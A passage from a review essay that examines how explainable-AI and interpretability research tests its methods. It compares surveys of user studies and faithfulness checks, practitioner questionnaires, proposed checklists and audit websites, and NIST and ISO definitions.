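Many researchers would say that this asks too much of a young field. Someone who has just noticed an odd neuron can't list every assumption behind a causal claim, and might have missed the neuron if they had stopped to try. Lin and Liu report three similar objections: that the field is engineering and not causal science, that formal disclosure is premature, and that authors would soon fill the new section with boilerplate.

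They reply to the first objection that their rule covers only papers that use causal language, so researchers who only describe what they saw don't have to follow it. Joshi and colleagues also accept that methods without guarantees may be good enough for exploration, and say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage such work.

This seems a fair answer as far as wording goes. Writing "this neuron is active for male doctors" is no harder than writing "this is the doctor neuron", and it helps the next researcher see which sentences to try. Lin and Liu's full protocol is harder to defend for early work. It requires a statement in the abstract, a numbered section of assumptions, a test or possible refutation for each main assumption, and a discussion of what follows if the assumptions fail. These requirements are reasonable for a claim that an auditor will use to decide whether a model is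 safe. For a first report of an odd neuron, a sentence naming the most obvious alternative explanation would provide most of the same benefit.

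## How research practice has changed since 2017

Lin and Liu's audits covered only causal claims about the insides of networks. Other researchers have counted how papers across the wider field test their explanations, and these counts are the best evidence on whether the calls for rigour changed research practice. Their estimates of the share of papers that tested explanations on people range from 0.7% to 29%.

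### Four counts

Miller and colleagues made the first, small count in May 2017, using the 23 articles on the reading list of an explainable AI workshop. They excluded a survey of the psychology of explanation and judged five other articles to be off topic, which left 17. Three of these were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the other 14, four (29%) had evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour. Only one of the 17 had based its method on research into how people explain things.

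The workshop's organisers had asked the community to suggest papers, so Miller and colleagues couldn't have picked them to suit their argument. But they meant the scan only as an illustration, and with 14 papers, each one changes the result by seven percentage points. Even if the papers had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 12% to 55%.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Meike Nauta and colleagues, provides a much better baseline. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words like "explain" and "interpretable". Of 606 results, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 of those introduced a new one. This is how the inventors of the 312 methods had tested them:

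- 58% measured some property of the explanations.
- 22% ran a study with people.
- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked convincing.

A paper could belong to both of the first two groups. Fewer than a quarter of the studies with people (about 16 papers in seven years) involved experts in a real application, the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

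The 58% figure makes the field look a little better than it is. In 73 papers, researchers measured only one property, often coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. An explanation can score well on coherence without being faithful to the model.

The coding also has some weaknesses. Two people checked whether 81 of the papers belonged in the review and agreed on 68, which is decent given that many of the 81 were hard cases. But this didn't test whether they agreed on how a paper had evaluated its method. Nauta and colleagues had one reader code that for each paper, and the first author then took a second look. They also skipped appendices, so they would have missed any user study that appeared only there.

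For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable or interpretable AI. A second search picked out 253 that also contained a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested explanations on people.

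This division treats all 18,001 papers that nobody read as having no human study. The second search required a word like "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" would be counted as having no human study unless the abstract also used one of the listed phrases.

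Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7%. That is correct, but they had no evidence that the error was that small. They could have checked with fairly little work by reading a random sample of 200 of the 18,001 papers. If 10% of the 18,001 had tested explanations on people, the sample would have contained about 20 such papers.

Nearly half of the 237 papers read used the language of human testing in the title or abstract without doing any. Among the 128 papers that did test with people, 13 didn't say how many took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

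Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model as the reader. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences: NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed:

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| The authors tested faithfulness | 56% |
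| They propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| They formally define interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| They ran a user study | 11% |
| They simulated a user study | 4% |

The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's 12,340 answers by hand and agreed with 22, an error rate of 12%. Errors at that rate matter most when the survey is counting something rare. If no paper had included a user study and Gemini wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, the survey would have reported user studies in 12% of papers. Gemini probably made fewer mistakes on this question, because it is hard to see a user study in a paper that doesn't have one, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to show that.

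The 56% is the share of papers that claim to test faithfulness, and Moshkovitz and colleagues deliberately did not use Gemini to assess the quality of the tests. Gemini also classified half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues had already found that researchers who present such models sometimes argue that they have nothing to test, though Jacovi and Goldberg reject that argument.

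### Is there a trend?

The figures for tests on people look like this side by side:

| Count | Papers | Reader | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a 2017 reading list | The researchers | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014 to 2020 | The researchers | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a database | A keyword search, then people | 0.7% |
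| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, mostly 2023 and 2024 | A language model | 11% |

Most of the differences in the last column come from which papers each team counted, so the column doesn't show that researchers nearly stopped testing explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues counted new methods from papers with a word like "explain" in the title, whose authors presumably care about explanation. The database search would also have caught papers that mention explainable AI in passing or apply a standard tool to new data.

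The share of papers with a user study also depends on the conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two 2025 conferences, 79 on computer vision and 108 on language. They found user studies in 19% of the vision papers and 20% of the language papers, nearly twice the share at the machine learning conferences. At these rates, a survey with 80% of its papers from machine learning conferences and the rest from these two would find a share of about 13%, while one with 30% from machine learning would find about 17%, with no change in research practice. Nauta and colleagues' twelve conferences included vision and language, so the drop from 22% to 11% is poor evidence of a decline. Neither team covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

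Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, while the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell. Earlier reviews had reported much less testing of any kind. One found that only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 included any evaluation beyond toy examples. That review drew on different publications, so comparing its figures with Nauta and colleagues' is less reliable than comparing years within a single survey.

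The later survey allows only a comparison of one year with the next:

| Conference | User study | Formal definition | Mainly mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 11% to 11% | 7% to 7% | 18% to 23% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 11% to 9% | 16% to 10% | 8% to 17% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 11% to 11% | 14% to 11% | 20% to 30% |

New topics evidently spread through the field much faster than new standards of evidence. Taken together, these figures suggest that tests on people are about as rare as ever, while measurement without people became more common, at least until 2020. The calls for rigour may have contributed to this increase, but with hundreds of competing methods, researchers also had their own reasons to want scores.

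### Citing a call and acting on it

Citations are a poor guide to influence. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited Miller and colleagues' 2017 paper. Six of those 11 tested their explanations on people, which is almost the same rate as among the rest. Eleven papers are too few to prove much, and papers were selected only if they already used words about human testing, so the comparison can't show whether people who read the 2017 paper are more likely to think of such testing.

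Suh and colleagues also unintentionally show that a citation can misreport its source. Miller and colleagues credited four of the papers on explanation in their 2017 scan with empirical testing, along with one paper they had judged off topic. Suh and colleagues write that none of the papers in the scan included any.

It is better evidence of influence when researchers actually use a test. Nauta and colleagues list which of their 361 papers used each kind:

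| Test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with one that people expect | about 60 |
| Measure the explanation's size | about 40 |
| Remove features one by one, in order of importance | about 30 |
| Ask people to predict the model's output (forward simulation) | 24 |
| Randomise the model's weights | 5 |
| Shuffle the training labels | 3 |

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 against using the most popular test as evidence of faithfulness. The last two tests are the control tests from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. That paper appeared in October 2018, so other researchers had little more than two years to adopt its tests before the review's cut-off. Even so, five papers is not many, and Adebayo was an author of one of them.

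Researchers who study evaluation have drawn on these calls more than researchers who invent methods. Nauta and colleagues used Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation to classify user studies, and took part of their definition of an explanation from the same paper. Suh and colleagues used Miller and colleagues' criterion to score papers. The number of papers that apply or evaluate existing methods without introducing a new one also rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020, though there were only 49 of them in the whole period.

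### How people choose and check a method

Counts of papers leave out what happens when somebody uses an explanation method in a project of their own. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people about a recent one. They call them researchers and practitioners, but 24 worked at universities and only six in industry. The respondents could give more than one answer about how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

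| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Didn't check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 5 |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure | 3 |

The commonest check is a risky one, since it would have rejected the accurate rule about asthma and pneumonia.

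Fifteen participants said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Participants chose methods mostly for practical reasons. Eighteen picked one because it was easy to use or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Together, the participants had used 40 different methods. Only three named regulatory compliance as a goal, although Doshi-Velez and Kim had cited the coming EU rules as a reason for urgency.

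Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. That may be true, but the survey included no question about why people had avoided metrics, and about a third of respondents had used one.

Twenty-six of the 34 respondents said the method had helped moderately or significantly. The researchers caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that in earlier work some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

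### Why the earlier calls didn't add up

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers had heard the earlier calls, but that the goal of an explanation, the tests of it and its eventual use rarely match. A team might set out to help doctors, test its method on a measure designed for something else, and publish a chart that no doctor can act on. They also argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before settling on goals and criteria. This makes results from different papers hard to compare and impossible to build on.

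Their surveys fit this account but don't test it. They would fit a simpler explanation just as well, that user studies take longer and cost more than computer experiments, and new methods are easier to publish. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention the cost. They also ask reviewers to count a well-posed problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution, which might change research practice more than any advice to authors.

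For authors, they offer a checklist of five questions. Here it is applied to the vendor that sells the bank lists of five features and calls them interpretable:

| Question | Common failure | The vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal defined precisely, for particular people? | A circular or missing definition | Could pass: the five facts that cost an applicant most, for loan officers |
| Could an experiment refute the main claim? | A claim taken as self-evident | Fails: "interpretable" rules nothing out |
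| Did anyone test faithfulness? | A picture offered as proof | Unknown until someone compares the lists with the network |
| Is there a concrete use? | "Helps trust" | Passes: checking refusals for mistakes |
| Did people test it in that use? | Only automatic scores | Fails: the vendor counted features |

None of the five questions listed by Moshkovitz and colleagues is new. Lipton asked for definitions in 2016, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for evaluations that match a paper's claims in 2017, and others had called for faithfulness and falsifiability by 2020. But reviewers can apply five questions more easily than a collection of position papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single paper satisfies all five, though they give examples of papers that satisfy each one.

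A checklist can more easily record whether a study includes a test than whether the test is good. A study that asked three doctors whether they found an explanation clear might satisfy the checklist's last question, and Suh and colleagues found many similar studies.

### Reviewing papers after publication

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want review to continue after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network had learned the same kind of mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Until then, readers had no good way to decide which to believe.

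Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and small corrections. Much of this material already exists, scattered across forums, chat servers and social media. Checking other people's work earns little prestige, so the site would give each person a public record of their contributions. Users would turn what they learned into guidelines that the community could keep revising, much like Wikipedia articles. The site would also track which claims depend on which results, and warn people following a claim if a result it depended on turned out to be wrong.

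They illustrate the kind of mistake a guideline could catch with an invented medical study. Its authors say they have found the parts of a model that recognise heart attacks, because copying in activity from those parts makes the answer "urgent" more probable. To see what could go wrong, suppose the model gives raw scores of 1 to "urgent", 2 to "not urgent" and 3 to a third, irrelevant answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score, so

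P(urgent) = e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e³) = 0.09.

Now suppose that the copied activity only lowers the third score, from 3 to 0:

P(urgent) = e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.24.

The probability has nearly tripled, but the model still ranks "not urgent" higher by one point. An auditor who compared the two raw scores would see that the parts did not affect the choice that matters to a patient.

Under the draft guidelines for mechanistic interpretability, researchers should also run their methods on random models and scrambled labels. The guidelines cite as the source for this the control tests that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps in 2018.

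Lan and colleagues haven't yet recruited the users that the website would need. They have built a small tool that uses a language model to check a claim about a circuit for ten kinds of evidence. Their toy example had eight of the ten, but its authors hadn't repeated the analysis from different random starting points or explored ties when they removed parts of the network. A tool like this checks only the written account, so it may favor a thorough description over a sound experiment. Lan and colleagues stress that passing an audit doesn't prove a claim.

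### Official definitions

Standards bodies have also begun to define the terms. NIST (2021), the American standards agency, argued that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. In its account, interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values. This is quite unlike Lipton's transparency, because a loan officer could interpret a score of −1 as a sign that the applicant is too risky for the bank without knowing anything about how the network calculated it.

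NIST also published four principles of explainable AI in September 2021. According to *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary of the draft, one principle is that explanations should be understandable to the individual user. Another is that they should correctly reflect the process that produced the output, which researchers call faithfulness. NIST separates two properties that many research papers had confused, but its principles don't specify which test of faithfulness a bank should use, and the available tests often give conflicting results.

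NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on the subject. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and methods that can serve the explainability objectives of groups such as industry and policy makers (ISO/IEC, 2025). That could help a bank find out which methods are available, but a catalogue of approaches doesn't give the bank a way to test the vendor's lists.

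### Do the foundations have to come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to give priority to definitions, goals and tests, though they don't want researchers to stop inventing methods. Their criticism is mainly of methods that are supposed to help somebody, not of research on networks for scientific understanding. They also answer three arguments for putting methods first.

One objection to building theoretical foundations for interpretability is that many current methods are broken, so building a theory around them would be a waste. On this view, researchers should drop those methods and try something else. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations could consist of a clear goal and a good test rather than theorems about existing methods, and that these would apply to future methods too.

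Another argument is that new methods help people now, while foundational work may take years. The researchers' own survey gives this some support: 26 users were satisfied, though eight of the 34 respondents hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct. The researchers answer that better foundations would save effort on dead ends, which seems likely but is hard to show in advance.

One argument for developing explanation methods without a theory is that deep learning itself developed this way. People found networks that worked, and theory still doesn't fully explain why they do. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning had a clear signal of progress. When a neural network made far fewer errors than the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest, nobody needed a theory to see which was better. They argue that explainability has no such signal, so they expect more ad hoc methods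 to add to the confusion.

The missing signal is an argument for better measurement more than for definitions. ImageNet didn't require a definition of vision, and Chang and colleagues' intruder test didn't require a definition of "interpretable". Moshkovitz and colleagues come close to accepting this when they list an "Imagenet" for explainability among the field's open problems. If someone found a few tasks on which good explanations made a large and obvious difference, researchers could probably make progress through trial and error, as they did with image recognition.

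Lan and colleagues take a middle position. They think mechanistic interpretability benefited from a free-form start, when nobody knew what good practice looked like, but now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They answer the objection that techniques change too quickly by saying that general approaches such as activation patching will last. Detailed guidelines for sparse autoencoders, however, might have been out of date before the community agreed on them, since Google DeepMind's team soon turned to other work. A rule that researchers should first try their method on a random network would still apply to later techniques.
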